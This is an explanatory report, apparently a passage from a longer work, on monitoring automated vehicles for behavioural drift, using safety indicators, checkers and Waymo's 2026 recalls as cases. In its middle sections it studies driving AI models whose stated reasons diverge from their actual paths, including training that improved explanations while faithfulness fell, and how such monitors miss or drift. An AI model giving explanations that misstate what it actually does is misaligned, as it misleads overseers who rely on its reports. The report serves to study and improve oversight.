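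The simulations also do not show how well the scores would match a real vehicle's performance. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to tell whether a competency assessment is correct. A driving system built as a single neural network may also have no explicit list of situations and probabilities from which to calculate the scores.

### Predicting failures and explaining disengagements

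Other researchers train a second model to predict when the first will fail. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) described a general method for predicting a vision system's failures directly from the sensor data, so that a robot can take precautions before it relies on a bad output. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) applied the idea to automated cars, with the aim of warning a human driver in time to take over.

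A failure predictor's error rates may not hold outside the setting in which they were measured. SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when camera images look unusual, predicted 77 per cent of failures in its original simulated tests. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) retrained two versions of it on about 126,000 images from a different simulator and tested them on 100 planned paths, nine of which people had labelled unsafe. One version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged none of the unsafe paths and 3 of the safe ones.

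The first result is based on nine unsafe cases, so it is compatible with a sensitivity from about 7 to 70 per cent. The two tests also measured different things. The original failures occurred in worsening weather, which changes the images, whereas a planned path can be dangerous in an ordinary scene.

Disengagements have many causes, which limits their use as a record of failures. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method for identifying, after a disengagement, the object responsible and the moment when that object began to behave unusually. In one scenario with several parked and moving objects, the method identified a vehicle that had unexpectedly cut in. For disengagements that didn't result from bad driving decisions, it gave the right answer in 568 of 600 frames, or 94.7 per cent. Successive frames of one event are much alike, so this is weaker evidence than 600 separate disengagements would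 be.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. In a "passive disengagement", the vehicle's own subsystems detect a failure or a dangerous situation and end automated driving. If an update made those subsystems less sensitive, passive disengagements would become rarer and the vehicle would appear safer.

A self-assessment can also be accurate without affecting the driving. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulation. In one failure, the sun blinded the vehicle, and its perception software correctly registered great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty badly, shifting its estimate of the other car's position well forward and accelerating into the car. A monitor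 that checked only the perception software's confidence could have justifiably raised an alarm here, but it would miss a bad plan made when perception was confident.

### Stated reasons and actual driving

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation before they produce a path. These explanations could partly make up for the lack of written norms. If the explanation reads "accelerate because the light has turned green" and the car then waits four seconds, the mismatch reveals the delay even without a rule about green lights. This works only if the stated reasons normally match the driving.

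*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a simple test. Software converts the planned path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out the intended action from the text. The pair scores 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Text that the software can't interpret also scores 0. After different kinds of training, a small version of the model achieved these averages:

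| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Match with the path (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating examples | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Adding a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Adding rewards for good reasoning and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Adding a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the explanations improved while the driving followed them less often. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought the model was becoming more trustworthy. The 0.85 may also be inflated, since the score appears to use the same rule that supplied the reward. Training on a measure can raise it without an equal improvement in what it is meant to represent.

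*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) reports similar figures for two other models trained by imitation. Their logical-consistency scores were 66.8 and 62.2 per cent, though the scoring method was different.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used a narrower test. They took scenes in which the text committed the car to a move left or right, and recorded on which side the planned path ended:

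| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, its successor | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% |

Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only the first stage of training, so its result doesn't contradict the 0.85.

These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because the test seems not to allow for bends in the road. Yu, Feng and Elbaum give an example from Alpamayo 1.5 in which the text was "nudge left" to avoid a bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text said. Small moves within a lane are easy to misjudge in this way.

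Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 and first judged the explanations alone. A third were unreliable, mostly because the scene didn't support their claims. People who could see the lane still found that the path didn't match the explanation in 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable explanations. The pairs came from scenes chosen for variety, so the rates don't represent ordinary driving.

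*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test that covers every step of the explanation. It uses the language model Gemini to check five links, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated justification. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, all five links held in 27.7 per cent of cases after imitation training, 43.4 per cent after further training on path accuracy, and 61.4 per cent when that further training also rewarded consistency.

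Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. If its errors on the five links were independent, it would agree with people on all five only 56 per cent of the time. The absolute percentages are therefore uncertain, but the differences between training methods are more informative because Gemini scored every method.

### Agreement without influence

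A model's explanations can match its driving even when their meaning has no effect on it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's text influences its driving by replacing the text while leaving the camera images unchanged. In the model ORION, text and action agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. When the group inserted an explanation that had accompanied braking throughout a drive on an empty road, the predicted path became 0.44 metres shorter on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

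Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text and actions agreed in only 13 per cent of cases at medium range from a stopped car, partly because the text still contained instructions to brake when the vehicle was already moving very slowly. Yet when the group inserted text about a car that wasn't there, the vehicle travelled about 20 metres less in the first 5.9 seconds.

Manalu and colleagues found a weaker influence. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path at most 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. The results are compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which they expect made the text more influential than usual. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning from other driving models barely changed their planning scores, while removing data on the car's own motion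 and route caused large drops. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), several such audits found that the reasoning was often ungrounded or only weakly connected to the path.

A mismatch monitor can be useful even if the text has no influence on the car's driving, because a change in the mismatch rate still shows that something in the model has changed. A more serious limit is that the monitor misses false explanations that match the car's behaviour. If the car waits at a green light and the text reads "stay stopped because the light is red", the monitor reports nothing because the text and the action agree.

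Yu, Feng and Elbaum built a monitor that gives a language model the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. The best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches between explanation and path and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. They ran the monitor only on explanations that people had already judged reliable, and a car on the road would not have that screening.

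Used as a danger warning, the same version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. The driving model produces ten paths a second, so it would raise about two false alarms every second.

### How a monitor drifts

A monitor's accuracy can change even if nobody edits the monitor. If a perception update moves the estimated position of stop lines half a metre closer to the car, a check for stopping before the line reports violations by cars that stop where they always did. Another update might merge the category "school bus" into "bus", after which a check triggered by school buses never applies. Better perception can also mislead. If it raises a monitor's sensitivity from 50 to 90 per cent, reports of real violations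 rise by 80 per cent even though the driving stays the same.

The share of episodes that a monitor reports is:

reported rate = s·v + f·(1 − v)

The log gives only the reported rate, while all three quantities on the right can change. For the monitor with a sensitivity of 95 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and one violation in 10,000 episodes, a tenfold increase in violations raises the reported rate from 1.01 to 1.09 per cent. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 1 to about 1.08 per cent has the same effect. To recognise the tenfold increase in violations, the developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

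A monitor that uses a language model as a judge can give different results when the model changes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum ran their lane-aware monitor with four different judges on the same 100 pairs. The judges caught 81 to 88 per cent of the mismatches, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. Switching from the most accurate judge to the least accurate would have raised the number of reports from 25 to 45 with no change in the driving. Three of the judges ran on other companies' servers, where a provider may be able to update a model without involving the developer.

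### Seeded violations and labelled samples

A developer can re-measure the monitor's sensitivity by testing it on known violations, which may come from old recordings, simulation or staged drives on a test track. If the monitor reports 170 out of 200, its sensitivity on that set is 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Running the same set through each new release shows whether the sensitivity has changed.

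The seeded violations have to enter as raw sensor data. If the developer inserts them into the list of detected objects instead, the test skips the perception software, which is the part most likely to have altered the monitor's accuracy. The seeded violations also need to be as hard to detect as real ones. A set recorded only on sunny days would not reveal a loss of sensitivity at night.

People can measure the false-alarm rate with relatively little work by running the monitor on a random sample of ordinary driving and labelling only the episodes it flags. If it flags 100 of 10,000 episodes and 99 of those flags are wrong, the false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent. Measuring sensitivity this way is much slower, because reviewers would have to search thousands of unflagged episodes to find a single missed violation. It is therefore best to use labelled samples to measure the false-alarm rate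 and seeded violations to measure sensitivity.

Human labels contain errors too. When a second person reviewed 19 hazardous cases for Yu, Feng and Elbaum, the two reviewers agreed in only 13 on whether the explanation was reliable. When violations are rare, reviewers' false labels can outnumber them, just as a monitor's false alarms can. If one episode in 10,000 is a real violation and reviewers wrongly label one compliant episode in 1,000 as a violation, 10,000 episodes produce about ten false labels and one real violation. Reviewing every apparent violation a second time removes most of these errors and adds little work.

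A developer can use up-to-date error rates to correct the log. In the red-light example that introduced the fifth premise, the log showed 18 violations both before and after an update. If seeded tests show that sensitivity fell from 90 to 45 per cent, the corrected totals are 20 and 40, and the drift is visible. But if the update introduced a kind of violation that the seeds don't include, the tests may still give 90 per cent, and the corrected total would be 20 in both months.

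## Self-monitoring as evidence in a safety case

A count of violations, even a corrected one, can settle whether a fleet may keep driving only if someone has stated in advance what the cars are supposed to achieve and how many violations would show that they no longer achieve it. In a safety case, the stated goal is a claim, and the threshold is part of a safety performance indicator.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to attach indicators to their safety cases and to use them while the product is in service. Koopman, the standard's principal author, defines an indicator as a metric, backed by evidence, that is paired with a threshold so that a claim stands only while the metric stays on the right side of it. The standard lets developers choose the thresholds.

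Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, pair the metric and threshold with an exposure, which is the period or number of occasions over which the developer counts events. A threshold of five violations means little until one knows whether it applies to 1,000 encounters or a million.

### Four claims about school buses

Take the imaginary fleet of 2,000 cars that meets 28,000 stopped school buses a week. Its developer claims that the cars stay stopped for school buses with active signals, with no more than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. The argument is that a car passes a bus illegally only if it fails to recognise the bus or its signals, recognises them and drives on anyway, or gets bad advice from remote staff. The developer therefore needs a claim about each of these, and one about the monitor. With invented thresholds, the case might look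 like this:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The car recognises stopped school buses and their signals | Tests on labelled recordings | At most 2 illegal passes a month that bus cameras film and the cars' logs lack |
| B. A car that recognises them stays stopped | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | At most 5 violations reported by self-monitors in 28,000 encounters |
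| C. Remote staff answer questions about buses correctly | Training records and tests | At most 2 wrong answers in 1,000 that a second person reviews |
| D. Self-monitors report at least half of all illegal passes | Seeded violations | At least 100 of 200 seeded violations caught in each release |

The self-monitor supplies the indicator only for claim B. It can't supply one for claim A, because a car that doesn't recognise a bus has nothing to report. Claim D is included because five reports could mean ten violations or a hundred, depending on the monitor's sensitivity.

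Similarly, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) observes that the standard and the literature around it contain many examples of indicators but usually don't explain why those indicators would keep a system safe. The paper proposes an argument pattern for stating that reasoning and finding situations that would undermine it. It also proposes "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the other indicators are performing as expected, and Claim D includes one.

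The weakest part of the school bus case is probably the list, in the sentence before the table, of ways a car can pass a bus illegally. Someone writing the case in August 2025 might well have left remote staff off that list. The wrong answer in Austin in January 2026 would then have breached no indicator, except perhaps the one based on bus cameras.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (2022), known as SACE, can help developers with this list. It provides reusable argument patterns and an eight-stage process. Developers first define where and how the system will operate, then look for hazardous scenarios there. A later stage covers what the system does when it is outside those conditions. The process makes omissions less likely, but people still have to think of the scenarios.

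### When the indicator crosses its threshold

Suppose the self-monitors report 14 violations in one week, against a threshold of 5. Reviewers watch the 14 recordings before concluding that the driving has become worse, and find that 13 show real violations. The latest seeded test still gives a sensitivity of about 50 per cent, so the monitor seems to be working as before. There were therefore probably about 26 illegal passes, or one in 1,080 encounters.

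Claim B has now failed. The top claim fails too, because the argument needs all four supporting claims and because one in 1,080 is far worse than one in 10,000. Claims A, C and D may still be true, so the engineers can start by looking at Claim B.

Someone with the authority to restrict the fleet then has to act. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee decided on the school bus fix, and the Safety Board decided on the recall. The company can quickly change what its cars do. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing with California's utilities regulator that it may alter the operating parameters of some or all of its vehicles at various times. The developer in the example could go back to the previous release or keep the cars off residential streets when school buses run.

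Suppose it chooses the second option and this removes 90 per cent of the encounters. The cars now meet 2,800 stopped buses a week and pass about 2.8 of them illegally. The self-monitors report about 1.4, the same as before the bad release. Someone looking only at weekly counts would think the fault had gone, though a child getting off one of the remaining buses is in ten times as much danger as before the release. The indicator prevents this mistake because it counts reports against the number of encounters. The cars now need ten weeks to meet 28,000 stopped buses, and in that time the self-monitors would again make about 14 reports.

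The restriction also adds the claim that, while it is in force, the cars rarely meet a stopped school bus. The safety case also needs an indicator for this claim, such as no more than 3,000 encounters a week.

It is better to agree on most of this before the threshold is crossed. A committee that meets after the alarm has to weigh the restriction against lost rides and public embarrassment, and may find reasons to wait for another week of data, which in this example would mean about 28 more illegal passes.

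### Practical drift on a runway

So far the indicator has detected an unintended change. Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, are more concerned with deliberate changes. They use the term "practical drift" for operators gradually loosening a system's safety margins, usually to improve performance. Each change looks harmless because nothing bad happens, and the system ends up riskier than anyone approved. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

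Practical drift is defined by risk and behavioural drift by conduct, so either can occur without the other. If a company disabled a backup computer, the risk would rise, but the cars would drive exactly as before until the main computer failed. A self-monitor can also easily miss practical drift because operators who relax a limit may relax it in the monitor as well. Denney and Pai therefore insist that the metric keep its original definition even when operators change the safeguard it measures.

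The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side. The safeguards include emergency braking and a "perception failover", which disengages the network when the centreline markings are obscured. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

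Before deployment, the failover works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 per cent. From this, Denney and Pai derive an indicator that allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions. The operators then relax the failover so that the network stays engaged through larger deviations, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. In the next 10 operations, the failover as originally specified fails 4 times. The indicator is breached, and the estimate of how often the failover works becomes:

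(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30 / 42 = 71 per cent

The four failures also mean that the markings were obscured at least four times, so the estimate for that rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Denney and Pai feed both new figures into a model of how the hazards and safeguards combine:

| Stage | Chance of running off the side, per taxi operation | Compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved baseline | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
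| Failover relaxed | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.5 |
| Emergency braking relaxed as well | 24 in 100,000 | 15 |

After the first change, the risk stays in the broad "low" category, and the relaxation might be acceptable. The second change raises the risk above the approved target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest tracking the ratio in the last column over time, since a steady upward trend would reveal practical drift before the category changed.

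An indicator alone would have shown only that one safeguard was performing worse than claimed. The risk model shows how much this affects the overall risk, which the person deciding on a restriction needs to know. But that result depends on the model's accuracy, and a safety case for city driving would have to cover many more hazards than one for a single runway.

Combining old and new data as the example does also makes drift harder to detect. In the last 10 operations the failover worked only 60 per cent of the time, but the 32 earlier tests keep the combined estimate at 71 per cent. With 3,200 earlier tests at the same success rate, it would still be almost exactly 75 per cent. The longer a developer's test record, the more slowly the estimate would register a change. The calculation assumes that the tests represent present operations, which is in doubt after a new release or a relaxed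 safeguard. It would be safer to give the old tests less weight, or to report the recent figure next to the combined one.

### A simple checker for a complex driver

Many engineers would rather use a monitor to prevent violations than to count them. In a doer/checker design, a complex component drives, and a simpler one tests each planned action and can override it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) explains that engineers can verify a simple component thoroughly, so a system can benefit from a complex component without depending on it for safety. Koopman and Wagner apply the idea to cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). The driving software doesn't have to meet the highest safety standard if the checker meets it and catches every dangerous action.

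The checker must run on hardware that a fault in the driving software can't disable, and its failures must be independent of that software's failures. Suppose the driving software plans a dangerous action once in 1,000 encounters. A checker that misses 1 per cent of these actions lets through one in every 100,000 encounters. If the two share some weaknesses, so that the checker misses 16 per cent, it lets through one in every 6,250.

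A checker can also break without anyone noticing, because it may go weeks without having to intervene, so the developer has to test it regularly with seeded faults. The vehicle also needs a separate, well-tested way to reach a safe place after the checker intervenes, because switching off the driving software on a freeway leaves the car in a live lane.

This design suits a rule about distance and speed because the checker can be little more than a formula and a range sensor. It is unsuitable for a rule about school buses, since recognising a school bus and its flashing lights takes a learned component much like the ones the checker is supposed to monitor.

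A checker could have partly avoided this problem in the school bus fault of 2025. Because the cars had already begun to yield, it could have recorded that the car was yielding to a school bus, then blocked any plan to pass until the bus's signals were off. This rule is simple, but it depends on the driving software having recognised the bus, and it could strand a car behind something wrongly labelled as a bus.

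A successful checker makes drift harder to see from the car's conduct. If the driving software plans 28 illegal passes a week after a bad release and the checker blocks 27, only one takes place. That is fewer than before the release, even though the driving software has become ten times worse and the fleet now relies on one safeguard. The developer should therefore attach an indicator to the number of checker interventions as well as to the number of violations that get through.

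### Should a vehicle help to certify itself?

A regulator, or someone acting for one, normally certifies a system by checking it against essential requirements before it enters service. But the system and its surroundings will change afterwards. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes an architecture in which the system keeps certifying, while it operates, that it still meets the requirements, and in which engineers can verify that it does this correctly.

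The argument for self-monitoring is strongest when something changes suddenly. If a car's front camera loses half its range, the car's software can measure the loss long before any inspector could. The car could cut its maximum speed at once and restore it when the camera recovers. A fixed certificate must either allow the old speed with a damaged camera or impose the lower speed on every car all the time.

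One argument against using self-monitoring as safety evidence is that the car's records can be incomplete. If a software update stops the car from recognising officers in dark raincoats, the car will still certify that it obeys officers. Verifying the certification software won't help, because the software would be working correctly on an incomplete record. The company that writes the software also has a conflict of interest, because it loses money each time the software takes a car out of service and makes many small choices about the thresholds for doing so.

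Much of the disagreement disappears if self-certification can only remove permissions. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 50 per cent of the weeks in which behaviour has drifted and in 1 per cent of other weeks. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of drift by 50, whereas a week without one only roughly halves them. An alarm is good enough evidence for a temporary restriction, and a false one means some lost rides. A week without an alarm is far too weak as evidence to justify driving in new conditions or lifting a restriction that someone else imposed. For those decisions, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the car's own perception, such as staged tests, roadside cameras or blind review of recordings by outsiders.

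Self-monitoring that can withdraw a car's permission to drive, but can't serve as proof of safety, still has drawbacks. A car that stops in the road because it has withdrawn its own permission may block an ambulance. People who see many withdrawals may also come to treat the absence of one as proof of safety, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

### Deviations that no claim covers

One objection is that an indicator tests only a claim that somebody wrote down. If Waymo's safety case had contained no claim about school buses, it would have had no indicator for them.

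The usual reply is to add outcome measures, which record harm or annoyance without regard to its cause. Crashes, citations and complaints are the main ones. They need no theory of what might go wrong, since a police officer who sees a car do something illegal can write a ticket whether or not the developer had thought of it. Waymo's recent faults show how differently these measures perform:

- Crashes exposed the hand-signal fault, but neither of the others. Waymo said there had been no reports of collisions at school buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, and none at the closed freeway lanes.
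- Citations accumulated in the school bus case.
- Complaints and videos contributed to both the school bus and the freeway cases. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, describes a ride in May 2026 in which his Waymo sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in pursuit.

Unlike most outsiders, Slade was aboard the car and saw what its sensors could detect, and he reached the opposite conclusion. Passengers could also report the four-second wait at green lights.

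Outcome measures tend to show a problem late. If one illegal pass in 1,000 led to a collision, the fleet with 28 illegal passes a week would have its first collision after about 36 weeks on average. Outcome measures are also easy to misread when the amount of driving changes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

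Broad totals can also hide a fault. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo said at about the time of the school bus recall that its cars had 80 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with a fault around stopped school buses, because such encounters make up a tiny part of all driving. A developer is more likely to find an unforeseen fault if it sorts outcomes by place, time and type of road user and looks for clusters.

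Changes in the law can also affect these measures. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that driverless cars can receive citations under California's new rules, so an increase in citations there may partly reflect the rules.

### Three remedies for closed freeway lanes

Once a developer has found a fault and corrected it, the safety case contains a new claim, that the correction works. Waymo has had to make that claim about closed freeway lanes several times in 2026. The recall report for 26E035, published by NHTSA, and the later accounts of recall 26E086 give this sequence:

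| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software between 16 and 29 June |
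| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes, in eight events | Narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes, in three events | Added restrictions, then stopped all driverless freeway rides |

Problems followed each remedy, but the evidence against some remedies is stronger than against others. The April measures included operational changes for closures in Phoenix that the road authorities had planned in advance. In May, the cars went wrong in a different way, by passing between cones from the next lane. The May events therefore show that the April measures didn't cover enough, but not that they failed at what they were designed to do.

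The June remedy was much broader. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

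Eight events in the autumn refute the claim that the updated cars stay out of closed lanes, but not the weaker claim that the software "improves" recognition, which is closer to what the recall report promises. Testing the weaker claim would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after June. The 13 cars or events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May can't be compared directly with the 8 events in the 37 days up to 6 November, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded it to more cities after July. It is also unclear whether any car entered a closed lane between July and September, because the published count starts on 1 October.

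Waymo or a regulator could test a claim such as "the car enters no more than one in 1,000 closures it encounters". The number of closures would have to come from road authorities or from people who review video, because the car's own count would leave out every closure it failed to recognise.

The restriction of 6 November involved a different kind of claim. It was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), and three cars drove into coned-off roadworks three days later. That would refute a claim that cars would no longer meet closed lanes, but it proves little against a claim that they would meet fewer, especially as all three cars may have met the same closure. Waymo evidently found the result inadequate, since it added further restrictions within two days.

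A restriction that keeps the cars off freeways altogether is much easier to monitor. The check needs only the car's position and a map of the freeways, so it works even if the car can't recognise a cone. A self-monitor could reasonably serve as the main evidence that this restriction holds. Rivers notes that Waymo handled its flooding fault similarly, by limiting where the cars could go while it had no full remedy.

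### What California asked for

On 11 November, before the new recall, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents that happened before the three events of 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November, one tried to overtake the rolling roadblock (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities on the day of the ban.

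According to CBS News, the DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The public statements do not specify a number of closures or a permitted error rate. Koopman welcomes the restriction and calls it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

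Waymo's continuing freeway tests, with trained specialists behind the wheel, could produce the evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. Waymo would also have to count each time a specialist took over because the car was heading for the cones. Otherwise the results would include the specialists' skill and overstate the software's.

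Under the California DMV's new regulations for 2026, local emergency officials can give manufacturers one kind of outside information directly, a temporary "do not enter" zone that any car already inside has to leave, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car can check its compliance from its position. If states sent freeway closures to cars in the same way, the cars would depend less on recognising cones. They would still need to recognise them, because road crews sometimes move cones without telling anyone.

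### What companies have to report

In the United States, federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that there is one. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the June recall on Monday 8 June 2026, and NHTSA dates the company's report 12 June. But the first event in that recall was on 11 April. The deadline runs from the company's decision, so it does little to make a company notice a fault sooner.

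The duty continues after the first report. When Waymo issued a recall concerning flooded roads before it had a full remedy, NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. In late November, Waymo was still developing a remedy for closed freeway lanes, The Straits Times reported.

A separate federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, with a five-day deadline for the more serious ones. In one such report, copied by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo crashed into a passenger car on a freeway in May 2026 and had to be towed, with no reported injuries. The order is a good source of data on crashes, which are one outcome measure, but Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane events.

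Rules elsewhere put more emphasis on monitoring in service. In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also requires reports on safety-relevant occurrences in service. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to arrange monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform, but the government plans to start the full authorisation scheme only in the second half of 2027.

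US federal rules don't require a company to tell NHTSA that an indicator of drift has crossed its threshold unless there has been a reportable crash or the company concludes that the cause is a safety defect. The company also doesn't have to publish its monitor's sensitivity, which outsiders need to know to interpret a report of few violations.
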